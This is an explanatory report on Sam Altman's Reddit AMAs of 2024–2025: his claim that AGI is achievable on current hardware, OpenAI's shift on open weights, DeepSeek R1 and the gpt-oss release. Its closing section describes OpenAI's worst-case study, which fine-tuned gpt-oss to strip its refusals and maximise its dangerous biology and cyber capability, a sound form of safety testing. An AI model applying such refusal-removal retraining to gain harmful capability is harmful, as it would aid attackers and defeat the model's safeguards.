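# Sam Altman's Reddit AMAs of October 2024 and January 2025

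## The two question sessions and how reliable the record is

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, took questions from the public on the discussion site Reddit on October 31, 2024 and January 31, 2025. Both sessions were AMAs ("ask me anything"), in which users post written questions in a thread and the guests choose which to answer. Colleagues joined Altman in both sessions, and many of the answers concerned products and release dates. Three of Altman's answers drew lasting attention. In October he wrote that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is achievable with current hardware. In January he wrote that OpenAI had been on the wrong side of history on open source, and that he found a fast takeoff, a quick rise from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI, more plausible than he had a couple of years earlier.

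AGI has no agreed definition. OpenAI's charter, which dates from 2018 according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This standard is economic, so a system could meet it without thinking as people do, and people could remain better at some work. Altman presumably had this definition in mind during the October session, but nobody restated it there.

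### The October session

OpenAI held the first session in r/ChatGPT, a Reddit forum for users of the chatbot, from 10:30 a.m. to noon Pacific time. The fullest transcript is in *redditで開催されたOpenAIのAMAの回答まとめ*, a post by a Japanese blogger, Martin, who copied out about 60 answers in English beneath Japanese translations. The post lists five guests: Altman; Kevin Weil, the chief product officer; Mark Chen, senior vice president of research; Srinivas Narayanan, vice president of engineering; and Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist. The thread's title omits Pachocki, and the transcript contains no answer from him.

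OpenAI had launched ChatGPT search that morning. *Introducing ChatGPT search* (OpenAI, 2024) explains that the feature lets the chatbot look things up on the web and answer with links to its sources. The session also served as publicity for it. When a user asked whether anything exciting would launch that year, Weil pointed to search. Altman also had ties to Reddit. NBC Los Angeles' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says new AI model is taking a while* described him as a former member of Reddit's board whose stake in Reddit had just grown to almost $1.5 billion. In May, Counts and Ghaffary's *Sam Altman, leader of OpenAI and one of Reddit's largest investors* (2024) had reported a partnership that would bring Reddit's content to ChatGPT.

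Many users asked about o1, which OpenAI had so far released only in a preview and a small version. OpenAI had trained o1, a reasoning model, to work through a problem in intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before answering. Altman told one user that the company was prioritizing o1 and its successors, and that it could not ship as many things at once as it wanted to.

### The January session and DeepSeek R1

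The second session ran from 2 to 3 p.m. Pacific time in the forum r/OpenAI. A notice on OpenAI's developer forum, *Reddit AMA with OpenAI's Sam Altman, Mark Chen, Kevin Weil, Srinivas Narayanan*, listed the subject as o3-mini and the future of AI. Altman, Chen, Weil and Narayanan returned, along with two new participants, the researchers Hongyu Ren and Michelle Pokrass. Pokrass led research for the company's API, the interface through which customers use a model that stays on OpenAI's servers.

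Ren and Pokrass had helped train o3-mini, which came out the same day. OpenAI (2025) presented it as a small, cheap reasoning model for science, mathematics and programming. It was also the first reasoning model available to free ChatGPT users.

The January session took place eleven days after a Chinese competitor, DeepSeek (2025), released R1 on January 20, a reasoning model that it said performed on par with o1. Anyone could download R1, and its MIT licence let them modify it, use it commercially or train other models on its outputs.

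DeepSeek published its training method as well. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) starts with an experimental version, R1-Zero, which learned to reason without any worked examples from people. The model wrote 16 attempts at each problem in mathematics, programming or logic. A program used fixed rules to score each attempt on whether the final answer was right and whether the reasoning was separated from the answer in the required format. Training then made the model more likely to produce attempts like those that scored above their group's average, and less likely to produce ones like the rest. Its first-try accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, while its chains of thought grew longer.

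Those chains were also hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese, so DeepSeek added several training stages for R1 itself. It began with thousands of examples of readable reasoning, rewarded the model for keeping to one language, and trained it further to be helpful and harmless in general conversation.

R1's implications for costs alarmed investors. On January 27 the chip maker Nvidia lost nearly 17% of its value, or more than $589 billion. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia loses $589 billion in market cap*, citing Forbes, called this the largest one-day loss for any company in history. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI makes its o3-mini reasoning model generally available* (2025) cited a Wired report that OpenAI had released o3-mini earlier than planned in response to R1. OpenAI had already previewed o3-mini in December, so R1 may have changed the release date but was not the reason OpenAI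 built the model.

DeepSeek called R1 "fully open-source", and people in the January session used the phrase just as loosely. The company had released the model's weights, the learned numbers that turn an input into an output. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own machines and modify it. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains a formal definition of open-source AI, also requires the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent one. R1 meets neither requirement. According to OSAI Index's *DeepSeek R1*, an assessment by a project that tracks the openness of AI systems, DeepSeek did not document the training data, and its public repository contains no training code. The accurate term for R1 is an open-weight model. OpenAI did not release the weights of o1, which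 customers could use only through ChatGPT or the API.

### What an AMA answer is evidence of

An AMA answer is good evidence of what Altman was willing to say in public that day, but much weaker evidence of his reasons, because the format leaves hardly any room to explain them. The October guests gave about 60 answers in 90 minutes, most of them only a line or two long. Martin's transcript includes sixteen answers from Altman. One is a picture of a strawberry, and only one, the eight-word answer about hardware, deals with AGI, with no interviewer there to ask what he meant.

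There is a small doubt about who wrote the answers. When a user asked whether the guests would use ChatGPT to reply, Altman wrote, "sometimes, yes. can you tell?" But OpenAI said in its closing note on the thread, which Martin gives only in Japanese, that the posts did not come from ChatGPT. Altman was probably teasing. Chen and Weil made a similar joke when a user asked how many Rs are in "strawberry", a question that language models were notorious for getting wrong. Both answered "3, but sometimes 2". One of Altman's longer answers also contains a slip, "hard decisions about we allocated our compute", that looks like hurried typing.

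A more serious limitation is that the guests chose which questions to answer. In October, one user asked each of the five guests a separate question. The user asked Altman how he saw the role of AI, and AGI in particular, in society over the next five years, and which social effects kept him awake at night. The user asked Pachocki what the biggest remaining obstacles to AGI were. The transcript contains only Narayanan's reply, which said that the model in voice mode could now handle interruptions and that working this into the product had been hard. Another user asked how the company was handling the departure of so many senior people, and then "How close are we to AGI?" Narayanan answered the first question, saying that he was sad to lose close colleagues but that talented people had joined and "we keep shipping", but nobody answered the second.

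Such silences may mean little, because a guest can miss a question in a busy thread or leave it to a colleague. In January a user asked why OpenAI was working with the US government's nuclear scientists and whether it had seen *Terminator*. VIVE's *OpenAI AMA* (2025), a post on a headset maker's blog, cites this as a pointed question that Altman did not answer, but Weil answered it at some length. Windows Central's *Sam Altman admits OpenAI has been on "the wrong side of history"* quotes Weil's defence of the scientists, who he thought would never feed unchecked model output into a nuclear calculation. VICE also complained that Altman had ignored other questions about open source. It is more certain that users asked in October for a date for AGI and the obstacles to it, and that the answer about hardware gave neither.

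Altman did choose one awkward question in October, "Seriously though — what did Ilya see?" It referred to Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and formerly its chief scientist. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* recounts that Sutskever and other board members dismissed Altman in November 2023, and that he returned five days later after employees protested. The board gave only vague reasons, and Sutskever soon said that he regretted his part, which left people to speculate that he had seen something alarming in OpenAI's research. Fortune (2023) reported that the investor Marc Andreessen posted the question on X that month. Elon Musk, another co-founder, replied that something must have scared Sutskever. The Reddit user repeated Andreessen's question word for word.

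Altman answered "the transcendent future". He called Sutskever an incredible visionary and credited him with championing, early on, some of the ideas that became o1. The reply is generous and doesn't mention the dismissal. Altman also goes along with the premise that Sutskever had glimpsed some remarkable technology.

Testimony in May 2026, in Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company, gave a different explanation. Sutskever told the court that he had spent about a year gathering evidence for the board that Altman showed a "consistent pattern of lying," according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). Helen Toner, also a former board member, described "a pattern of behavior" with no single cause, which involved Altman's honesty and his resistance to the board's oversight. Fortune (2026) reported her testimony, along with Sutskever's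 explanation that he had changed sides and backed Altman's return to keep the company from being destroyed.

Both witnesses described Altman's conduct, not a discovery like the one the joke imagines. According to Calcalist, Sutskever argued that such conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", including the safe development of AGI. Their testimony does not support readers who took Altman's reply as a hint about secret research.

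### Transcripts and press reports

The wording of most October answers is reliable. Martin kept Altman's lower-case style and his slips, and the transcript agrees with the CNBC report that NBC Los Angeles carried and the partial transcript in Shopifreaks' *Highlights from OpenAI's Ask Me Anything on Reddit* (2024) where they overlap. However, the five-part question appears in full only in Japanese, with a one-line English summary in brackets, and answers on European regulation, image input for o1 and, most importantly for this report, open source are missing.

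Neowin's *Sam Altman and OpenAI executives outline future plans in Reddit AMA* includes the open-source exchange, but its editors tidied the language throughout. They spelled out Weil's "IMHO" and corrected Altman's slip about compute. When asked for a bold prediction for 2025, Altman wrote "saturate all the benchmarks", meaning that scores on the standard tests would reach their maximum; Neowin added the subject "AI models". These edits don't change the meaning. The larger drawback is that Neowin never identifies which guest gave which answer, including the October reply on open source.

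Paraphrases are riskier to rely on. A summary on OpenAI's developer forum, *Reddit AMA with Sam Altman, Kevin Weil, Srinivas Narayanan, and Mark Chen* (2024), confirms the gist of the open-source reply but overstates another. When a doctor asked whether OpenAI planned to train models on medical literature, Weil said he loved the idea and asked which sources were missing. The summary turned this into a statement that OpenAI "is exploring" such training.

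The January record is more fragmentary because each reporter quoted the answers that seemed newsworthy. This matters little for the open-source answer, which two sources give in the same words. Sherrer (2025), in *Sam Altman Says OpenAI Has Been on "The Wrong Side of History"*, prints the question and reply in the original lower case, and the programmer and blogger Willison (2025) adds capitals. The headline of Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is 'on the wrong side of history'* (2025) changes Altman's "have been" to "is".

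The reported dates need more checking. Windows Central places the first AMA in November instead of October, and VIVE dates o3-mini's release to February 3, three days after the date on OpenAI's announcement. VIVE's quotations seem more reliable than its dates. It keeps Altman's lower case and the dots where he trailed off in the takeoff answer, and in another reply it keeps an opening "yeah" that Sherrer drops, which suggests that someone copied the words directly from the thread.

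## The claim that AGI is achievable with current hardware

In Martin's transcript of the October AMA, a user asked, "Is AGI achievable with known hardware or will it take something entirely different?" Altman replied, "we believe it is achievable with current hardware".

He didn't explain "current hardware", and the phrase could express claims of very different strength:

- AGI needs no new kind of computing. OpenAI trains its models on graphics processors (GPUs), chips that carry out huge numbers of simple calculations side by side. In this sense a faster GPU designed years later still counts as current hardware, while a quantum computer does not.
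- The chips on sale in 2024 are good enough, provided that a developer buys enough of them.
- The machines already installed in 2024 are enough, and only better software and training methods are missing.

If the machines already installed are enough for AGI, then existing types of chip are enough too. The converse does not hold, so a critic could show that OpenAI needed far more machines than it had in 2024 without casting doubt on GPUs as a technology.

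The user's wording supports the most modest claim, that AGI needs no new kind of computing. The user contrasted known hardware with "something entirely different", which wouldn't describe more of the same chips. Altman changed "known" to "current", which fits actual products a little better, but one changed word in a quick reply is weak evidence that he meant more. Neither the question nor the reply refers to the machines OpenAI was already using.

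Altman gave neither a date nor a cost. "Achievable" means only that some way of using current hardware would produce AGI, whether or not anyone has found it. This makes the claim hard to refute, because if AGI still did not exist in 2040, Altman could reply that researchers had not yet found the right method.

Altman also did not distinguish between the computing needed to train an AGI and the computing needed to run it for customers. A company could own enough chips to train an AGI but far too few to offer it to the public, especially if it is a reasoning model, which uses extra computing every time it answers. Weil told another user that OpenAI would pursue both better base models and more computing at the moment of answering.

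### Chen's reply about architectures

Another user followed up by asking whether AGI was possible with known neural network architectures (the basic designs of AI models) or needed fundamental scientific breakthroughs. Chen replied, "Does it count if the architecture breakthrough is proposed by an existing LLM?" An LLM is a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT.

The reply is partly a joke and doesn't give a yes or no. It leaves open the possibility that AGI needs a new architecture, and adds that existing models might help find one. In this session, then, OpenAI's leaders were confident that current hardware could support AGI but noncommittal about the design of the software.

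Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and co-founder, was later much firmer. Big Technology's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* quotes him as saying in 2026 that the debate about how far text models could go was over, and that these models were "going to go to AGI". In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, he dismissed the choice between the transformer (the standard language model architecture) and an alternative as one of the "details". Altman was more cautious, telling Forbes that AGI would take "a lot of medium-sized breakthroughs" but probably not a big one, according to techyes' *Sam Altman kinda-sorta-almost declares AGI*. That is a fair answer to the question Chen dodged, and is compatible with Altman's claim about hardware.

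### Objections to the claim

Tangermann called the claim "bold but largely meaningless" in *Sam Altman Says AGI Is "Achievable With Current Hardware"*, an article for the technology site Futurism. He mainly objected that Altman had not clarified what he meant by "current hardware". He also noted that experts still argue over the definition of AGI.

The user's question supplies much of the missing meaning of "hardware", which weakens the complaint about that term. The complaint about AGI is harder to answer. OpenAI's charter defines AGI in economic terms, but the company has also described it as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans" (quoted in VentureBeat, 2025). A system could meet one of these standards but not the other, and Altman cited neither.

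Tangermann compared the claim to Elon Musk's promise that the hardware in Tesla's cars would let them drive themselves. Tesla later removed the promise from its website, and Musk admitted that even the newest cars might need better hardware. The comparison works better if Altman meant machines already installed than if he meant GPUs in general, because OpenAI can keep adding GPUs, while a car's owner is stuck with the computer it came with. Tangermann also pointed out that much of OpenAI's valuation depends on investors believing in AGI. That is a good reason not to treat Altman's confidence as evidence in itself, though it doesn't show that he was wrong.

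Windows Central's *Sam Altman believes AGI is "achievable with current hardware"* contrasted the answer with Altman's reported plan to spend $7 trillion over many years on 36 semiconductor plants and additional data centers. The plan mostly concerns the quantity of hardware, though, and someone who thinks AGI will take an enormous number of GPUs would want more chip factories.

The plan is hard to reconcile with the idea that the machines installed in 2024 were enough for AGI, though it doesn't strictly contradict it, because Altman may have wanted the extra chips to serve AGI to billions of people once it existed. It is less clear whether the plan conflicts with the idea that 2024 chip designs were good enough. Plants that take years to build would probably make newer designs, but that doesn't mean the older ones were inadequate.

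Altman's and Weil's remarks in the session are better evidence on this point. Altman said that limited computing power forced hard decisions on OpenAI, and he also blamed the complexity of its models for the slow pace of releases. Weil said that OpenAI needed to "scale compute" before it could release Sora, its video generator, and when a user asked what present ChatGPT would get for its birthday, he answered "GPUs!" These remarks suggest that they did not think OpenAI's existing hardware was sufficient for everything they wanted to do. But the shortage they described came from running many projects at once, so OpenAI could still have had enough computing power for a single project.

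The headline of TechRadar's *ChatGPT-5 won't be coming in 2025, according to Sam Altman* declared "superintelligence" achievable with today's hardware, although the article correctly quotes the question and answer, which both concern AGI. Superintelligence usually means AI far beyond human ability, so the headline attributes a much larger claim to Altman. The article makes the reverse mistake when it reports that Altman had predicted AGI within "a few thousand days". As Tangermann notes, Altman's September 2024 essay "The Intelligence Age" applied that figure to superintelligence. Readers who combined the two errors could think that Altman had put a date on the hardware claim.

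### Altman's forecasts about agents and benchmarks

Altman and Weil each made a related forecast in the same session, and these are easier to check. A user asked what the next breakthrough in the GPT line would be and when to expect it. Altman gave no date but said that "the thing that will feel like the next giant breakthrough will be agents", meaning AI systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. Weil predicted that ChatGPT acting on its own would be "a big theme in 2025", which TechRadar mistakenly attributed to Altman.

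The forecast about agents has held up well. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it promoted the model above all as an agent that could operate a computer through the screen, as a person does. Franzen (2026) reports in *'Welcome to the AGI era'* Brockman's view that it was the first agent to do this in an extremely useful way. However, Brockman told Stratechery that there was some truth in the criticism that OpenAI had been late to the shift towards agents.

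The other forecast, to "saturate all the benchmarks" in 2025, fared worse. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025), introduced in October 2025, tested AI agents on real freelance projects that clients had paid professionals to do. The best agent's work was at least as good as the professional's on 2.5% of the projects.

This test did not exist when Altman wrote, so a charitable reading of his forecast, limited to the benchmarks of October 2024, would exclude it. Taken literally, though, his forecast covered "all" benchmarks and was always likely to fail, because researchers keep writing harder tests as models master the old ones. The index is a particularly relevant exception because it measures paid work, the subject of OpenAI's charter definition of AGI.

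*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 41.3% on the index, more than 16 times the best result 13 months earlier. Agents still fell short of the professionals on most projects, however.

OpenAI's results from September 2026 are just as uneven. Schoon reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, 'the world's most intelligent and aligned model'* that the company, using Altman's verb, said Astra "saturates" FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists scores of 97.6% on that test, 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, which measures how well a model copes with unfamiliar environments, and 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test. But Astra scored 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding benchmark, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which OpenAI lists under professional work.

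### From "Reflections" to the "AGI era"

On January 5, 2025, between the two AMAs, Altman published an essay called "Reflections". In it, as quoted by VentureBeat, he wrote that OpenAI was "now confident we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it". This goes further than his October AMA answer, in which he said only that suitable hardware existed.

"Reflections" gave no date for AGI. In a Bloomberg interview published the same day, Altman said it would probably arrive during "this president's term", which ends in January 2029. The critic Gary Marcus responded with examples of o1 falling well short of AGI, and argued that making language models larger may have begun to bring diminishing returns. If he was right, more GPUs alone would not be enough. That would count against OpenAI's confidence in its method, but the hardware claim could still be true, since a better method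 might also run on GPUs.

Altman later questioned the term itself, telling CNBC in August 2025 that AGI was "not a super useful term" (Newsio, *Sam Altman now says AGI, or human-level AI, is 'not a super useful term'*, 2025). According to Windows Central, he suggested on a later podcast that AGI might already have "whooshed by". He told Forbes that OpenAI had "basically" built AGI or come very close, then said a few days later that he had meant this as "a spiritual statement, not a literal one".

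By July 2026 Altman was saying in a podcast interview that AGI was very close, according to 龙's *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年*. He also recalled that when OpenAI first approached cloud companies, chip makers and energy suppliers about its computing plans, nearly all called the plans crazy. His account is consistent with a belief that existing chips would be enough for AGI, but only in extraordinary numbers.

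The phrase "AGI era" came from Brockman, at a press briefing for the launch of GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026) reports that he said "I think it might be about this model" when discussing whether Astra could mark the arrival of AGI, and that he closed with "Welcome to the AGI era". *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (Forlini, 2026) quotes him saying, more carefully, that "it's not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era".

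Brockman was giving his own opinion, which headlines overstated as an announcement by OpenAI. "For me personally, I do think we're there," he said, according to NDTV (2026), which adds that the official documentation for Astra did not formally declare AGI. When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was declaring AGI, Brockman called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes the exchange from The New Stack and concludes that AGI had become a marketing term.

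Altman himself seems to have expected AGI slightly later. Four days before the briefing, the headline of Ledge.ai's *OpenAIアルトマンCEO、年末までに「AGIと呼べる」内部システムを持つ見通し* (2026) reported he expected OpenAI to have an internal system that "can be called AGI" by the end of the year. It described Astra as having the abilities of an AI research intern.

### Whether GPT-6 Astra confirms the claim

Astra confirms the hardware claim only if it is AGI, and the evidence is against its being AGI by the charter's standard. Anthropic's November comparison put Astra at about 21% on the Remote Labor Index. The index covers complete freelance projects, so Astra could still outperform people at many routine office tasks. But a system that matches professionals on one project in five does not seem to outperform humans at "most economically valuable work". TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says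 the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* points out that OpenAI left GDPval, its own test of such work, out of the launch materials.

If Brockman is right, though, and Astra is AGI, what that means for Altman's claim depends on the hardware OpenAI used. Aidan Clark, a vice president of research, told reporters that Astra was the company's largest training run "by far" and its first on more than 100,000 GPUs at its Stargate site in Texas. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, described the hardware as "~100K+ Nvidia Grace Blackwell NVLink72", according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest model* (2026). Huang must have been counting GPUs, as the article's headline does, rather than server racks, as its text does. Each rack holds 72 GPUs, so 100,000 racks would hold 7.2 million.

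These are conventional GPUs, made faster and connected in greater numbers. If Astra is AGI, then AGI needs no new kind of computing. The Reddit user's question best supports this interpretation of Altman's claim.

It would not quite prove that the chips on sale in 2024 were good enough. Nvidia announced Blackwell in March 2024 but only began shipping it in quantity around the end of that year. "Grace Blackwell" also covers an upgraded version from 2025, and Huang's description does not distinguish between the two. Older GPUs do the same kind of arithmetic more slowly, so a larger cluster of them might have completed the same training run at a higher cost. Outsiders can't easily work out how large that cluster would have to be, because Brockman declined to discuss the model's architecture and other internal details.

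Astra neither supports nor refutes the idea that the machines already installed in October 2024 were enough for AGI. OpenAI trained it on GPUs it did not have at the time, and did not announce the Stargate project until January 2025. A better training method might have produced the same model on less hardware, but OpenAI did not wait for one. PC Gamer reports plans to bring 400,000 GPUs online for Astra's successor.

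## The claim that OpenAI was on the wrong side of history on open source

Altman's tone on open source changed sharply between the two AMAs. In October 2024 he defended keeping OpenAI's model weights private. He argued that, given OpenAI's strengths, offering models through an API was "an easier way to hit the safety threshold". In January 2025, when a user asked whether OpenAI would release model weights and publish research, he replied that "we have been on the wrong side of history here".

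Reports of the January question tended to mention only half of it. Willison describes it as a question about releasing weights, and Fortune as one about publishing research. The user asked about both, so "here" in Altman's answer presumably refers to both.

The rest of the reply is more guarded than the famous phrase. Altman began with "Yes, we are discussing", which commits OpenAI to nothing. He said that he "personally" held this view and that "not everyone at OpenAI shares this view". A chief executive's opinion carries weight, but he was describing a disagreement and did not announce a decision. He wrote that OpenAI needed "to figure out a different open source strategy", so he did not yet have one, and he didn't promise that the strategy would include the company's best models. He also said it was "not our current highest priority".

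The phrase "wrong side of history" is also ambiguous. Altman may have meant that OpenAI should have shared more of its work, or that open models were going to succeed and OpenAI had bet against them. The second would be a business forecast, not an admission of wrongdoing. He gave no reasons that would show which he meant.

### The safety argument for closed models

Altman's October answer was very short. Spelled out, the argument goes roughly like this:

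1. OpenAI should offer a model only if the risk of serious harm from it stays below some threshold.
2. A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for misuse, add safeguards later and cut off abusive users. It loses these powers over any copy of the weights that someone else has downloaded.
3. OpenAI is good at building and running such services.

An API is therefore the easier way for OpenAI to meet its threshold. This doesn't rule out an open model that is safe enough, and because the argument depends on OpenAI's particular strengths, it doesn't imply that other developers are wrong to release weights.

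A critic could attack the argument by showing that misuse gets past API safeguards, or that a particular model would be harmless even if someone were determined to abuse it. A critic could also accept some extra risk and argue that the benefits of openness outweigh it. Altman did none of this in January. He could believe without contradiction that OpenAI had shared too little and that an API was still the safer way to offer a powerful model.

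Altman evidently continued to believe that releasing weights means losing control. In July 2025 he wrote on X, as quoted in *OpenAI CEO* (2025), that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back". The following month, OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) warned that attackers could retrain an open model to remove its refusals or make it more harmful, and that OpenAI could then neither add protections nor revoke access.

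### DeepSeek and the related answers

Another user asked in January whether DeepSeek had changed Altman's plans for future models. He called DeepSeek's R1 "a very good model" and said that OpenAI would produce better ones, "but we will maintain less of a lead than we did in previous years".

TechCrunch merged this reply with the one about open source, though Fortune's report shows that Altman was answering two different questions. Slashdot's *Sam Altman* reproduces the merged version, in which the need for a new open-source strategy and the shrinking lead appear in a single quotation. A reader would naturally conclude that Altman wanted a new strategy because the lead was shrinking. That may have been his reasoning, but he did not say so.

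Later figures fit his forecast loosely. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives two estimates of how far the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones, both about four months. One is based on the research group Epoch AI's index of general capability and the other on the length of the tasks that models can complete. These estimates compare all open models with all closed ones, while Altman was talking about OpenAI's own lead and how it had changed since earlier years. The gap also changes with every launch, and Mozilla's ranking dates from September 1, 2026, two days before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra.

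When a user asked in a follow-up about releasing models that were no longer state of the art, Weil replied, "We'll definitely think about doing more of this." According to VIVE, the user gave GPT-2 and GPT-3 as examples, although OpenAI had already released GPT-2's weights in 2019. Pokrass pointed out elsewhere in the session that the company had also open-sourced a version of Whisper, its speech recognition model. One Slashdot commenter argued that old models were the wrong thing to offer because most open-source developers could not run a giant model of any age. The commenter thought they would prefer a small model that ran on an ordinary gaming GPU and did not compete with OpenAI's main products.

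R1, which displayed its chain of thought, had a clearer effect on OpenAI's openness about its models' reasoning. When a user asked whether OpenAI would let people see all of its models' thinking, Altman promised "a much more helpful and detailed version of this, soon", though not the complete text, and added, "credit to r1 for updating us".

Weil said OpenAI was reluctant to show the entire chain of thought because competitors could then copy the model more easily. They could do so through distillation, which means training a weaker model on the outputs of a stronger one. A full chain of thought gives the weaker model intermediate steps to imitate as well as the final answer. OpenAI already suspected DeepSeek of having taken its intellectual property. Weil's concern was therefore commercial, and separate from the safety threshold that Altman had invoked in October.

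### Why Altman's position changed

The timing suggests that DeepSeek was responsible, since it had just released R1's weights and many people admired it for doing so. However, Altman did not credit R1 in the open-source answer, though he explicitly credited it for the change on chains of thought. OpenAI's leaders had also been debating open models since long before R1.

On October 1, 2022, two months before the launch of ChatGPT, Altman emailed OpenAI's board about open source. Willison (2026) quotes the email, which became public in Musk's lawsuit. Altman reported "extensive discussions around open source strategy" and proposed releasing a language model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on their own computers. He wanted to do this before Stability, the company behind the open image generator Stable Diffusion, or anyone else did. He wrote that such a release would help put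 other developers off publishing models of comparable strength, and that new projects would find it harder to raise money.

The reasoning is that a good free model makes a newcomer's similar model worth less, so investors have less reason to fund it. OpenAI would give up little by releasing a model at the level of GPT-3, which was already two years old, as long as it could sell something better.

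The email shows that Altman saw open models as a way to weaken competitors in 2022. It is weaker evidence of his thinking in January 2025, because the market had changed. DeepSeek, Meta and the French company Mistral had all released open models by then, so OpenAI could no longer hope to keep rivals from releasing them. It could only compete for the developers already using those models.

Customers gave OpenAI a reason to offer an open model. Goldman (2025), in *Why OpenAI caved to open-source*, interviewed industry insiders who thought DeepSeek was only part of the explanation. Naveen Rao of the data company Databricks gave the examples of a financial firm that doesn't want customer data to leave its systems and a manufacturer that wants AI inside factory equipment with no internet connection. Neither can use a model that runs only on OpenAI's servers. Rowan Curran, an analyst at Forrester,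 similarly pointed to large customers that need to run part of a project in their own data centres. Google already offered such customers its open Gemma models alongside its closed Gemini ones.

Rao also thought that OpenAI wanted to take influence away from Meta, which he called the standard-bearer for open-source AI in the West. Altman encouraged that impression by promising on X that OpenAI would not do "anything silly" like excluding services with more than 700 million monthly users, as Meta's licence did.

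Evidence that Altman acted on principle is harder to find. His phrase sounds moral, and OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, argued in March 2025 that open models would spread democratic values. But Lehane said in the same post that closed models contained safeguards that protected America's strategic advantage and prevented misuse. Rao accused OpenAI of "talking out of both sides". The two positions are compatible if OpenAI opens its weaker models and keeps the strongest ones closed, but a company protecting its revenue would do the same. A release that hurt OpenAI's business would have been better evidence of principle. Rao predicted that OpenAI would not make one, because it could not afford to give away a model that competed with the ones it sold.

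Competition and customer demand therefore explain the most, and R1 probably made both more urgent.

### The gpt-oss models

Altman announced on March 31, 2025, two months after the AMA, that OpenAI would release an open-weight model. Reuters' *OpenAI plans to release open-weight language model in coming months* reported that the company intended to ask developers how to make it useful. By early July, OpenAI had postponed the launch once. On July 11, the week before the planned release, Altman postponed it again without setting a new date, so that staff could run more safety tests and review "high-risk areas". The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025) quoted OpenAI's Aidan Clark explaining the delay. "This one can't be deprecated," he wrote, meaning that OpenAI could not withdraw the model as it does with old models in its API.

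The delay lasted less than four weeks. On August 5 OpenAI released two text-only reasoning models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. The larger has 117 billion parameters (individual weights) and runs on a single data-centre GPU. The smaller needs 16 gigabytes of memory and can run on a laptop, much like the product in Altman's 2022 email. Jackson (2025), in *OpenAI Launches GPT-OSS, Its First 'Open' AI Models Since 2019*, compared the larger model's performance to that of o4-mini and the smaller one's to that of o3-mini, the model whose launch had prompted the January AMA. OpenAI had released better models than the outdated ones Weil had discussed, but not its best.

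Both models also show their full chain of thought. OpenAI had evidently decided that it could accept competitors copying the reasoning of these two models.

OpenAI kept the training data and the methods behind its leading models private. In *OpenAI launches its first open model in years*, Goldman (2025) cites Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis, who said that OpenAI had deliberately built the gpt-oss models from publicly known components. The January question also covered publishing research, where OpenAI changed much less. Goldman adds that OpenAI declined to compare gpt-oss with Chinese open models and left that to others.

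Her article dates GPT-2 to 2020 instead of 2019 and calls it OpenAI's last open model before gpt-oss. It was the last open *language* model, but in between OpenAI released the weights of Whisper and CLIP, which matches images with text.

### Testing the worst case

OpenAI answered the safety argument most directly in a study it published with the models. In *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed that somebody would try to use gpt-oss to cause harm. Testing only the finished model, with its refusals in place, would then underestimate the danger. So they trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in two dangerous fields, as an attacker might, and called this procedure malicious fine-tuning.

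For biology, they gathered tasks related to creating threats and trained the model on them while it could browse the web. For cybersecurity, they had the model write and run code to solve capture-the-flag challenges, exercises in which the solver breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. They compared its results with those of other open and closed models.

The retrained gpt-oss did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that itself fell below "High" capability in both fields under the Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. Compared with other open models, the retrained version might add slightly to what was possible in biology, but it did not advance the field substantially. On most of the biology tests, at least one existing open model came close to matching it without special training. An internal safety group reviewed the work and agreed that gpt-oss-120b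 had not reached the High level. Wallace and colleagues write that the results contributed to the decision to release the model.

Wallace and colleagues argue that losing control of the weights after release is tolerable for this model, because even a skilled attacker would not get anything very dangerous out of it. The study does not refute the October argument, since it never suggests that OpenAI could keep control of the weights, but it is a good reply and much better than anything in the January answer.

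The test has two weaknesses. First, OpenAI measured what its own staff could extract in the summer of 2025. Its strong training technology made the test demanding by the standards of the time, but the weights will remain available to people with better training methods and tools. Second, the comparison with other open models becomes easier to pass as those models improve. If every developer reasons that its release adds only a little to what is already available, the total risk can still grow a great deal.

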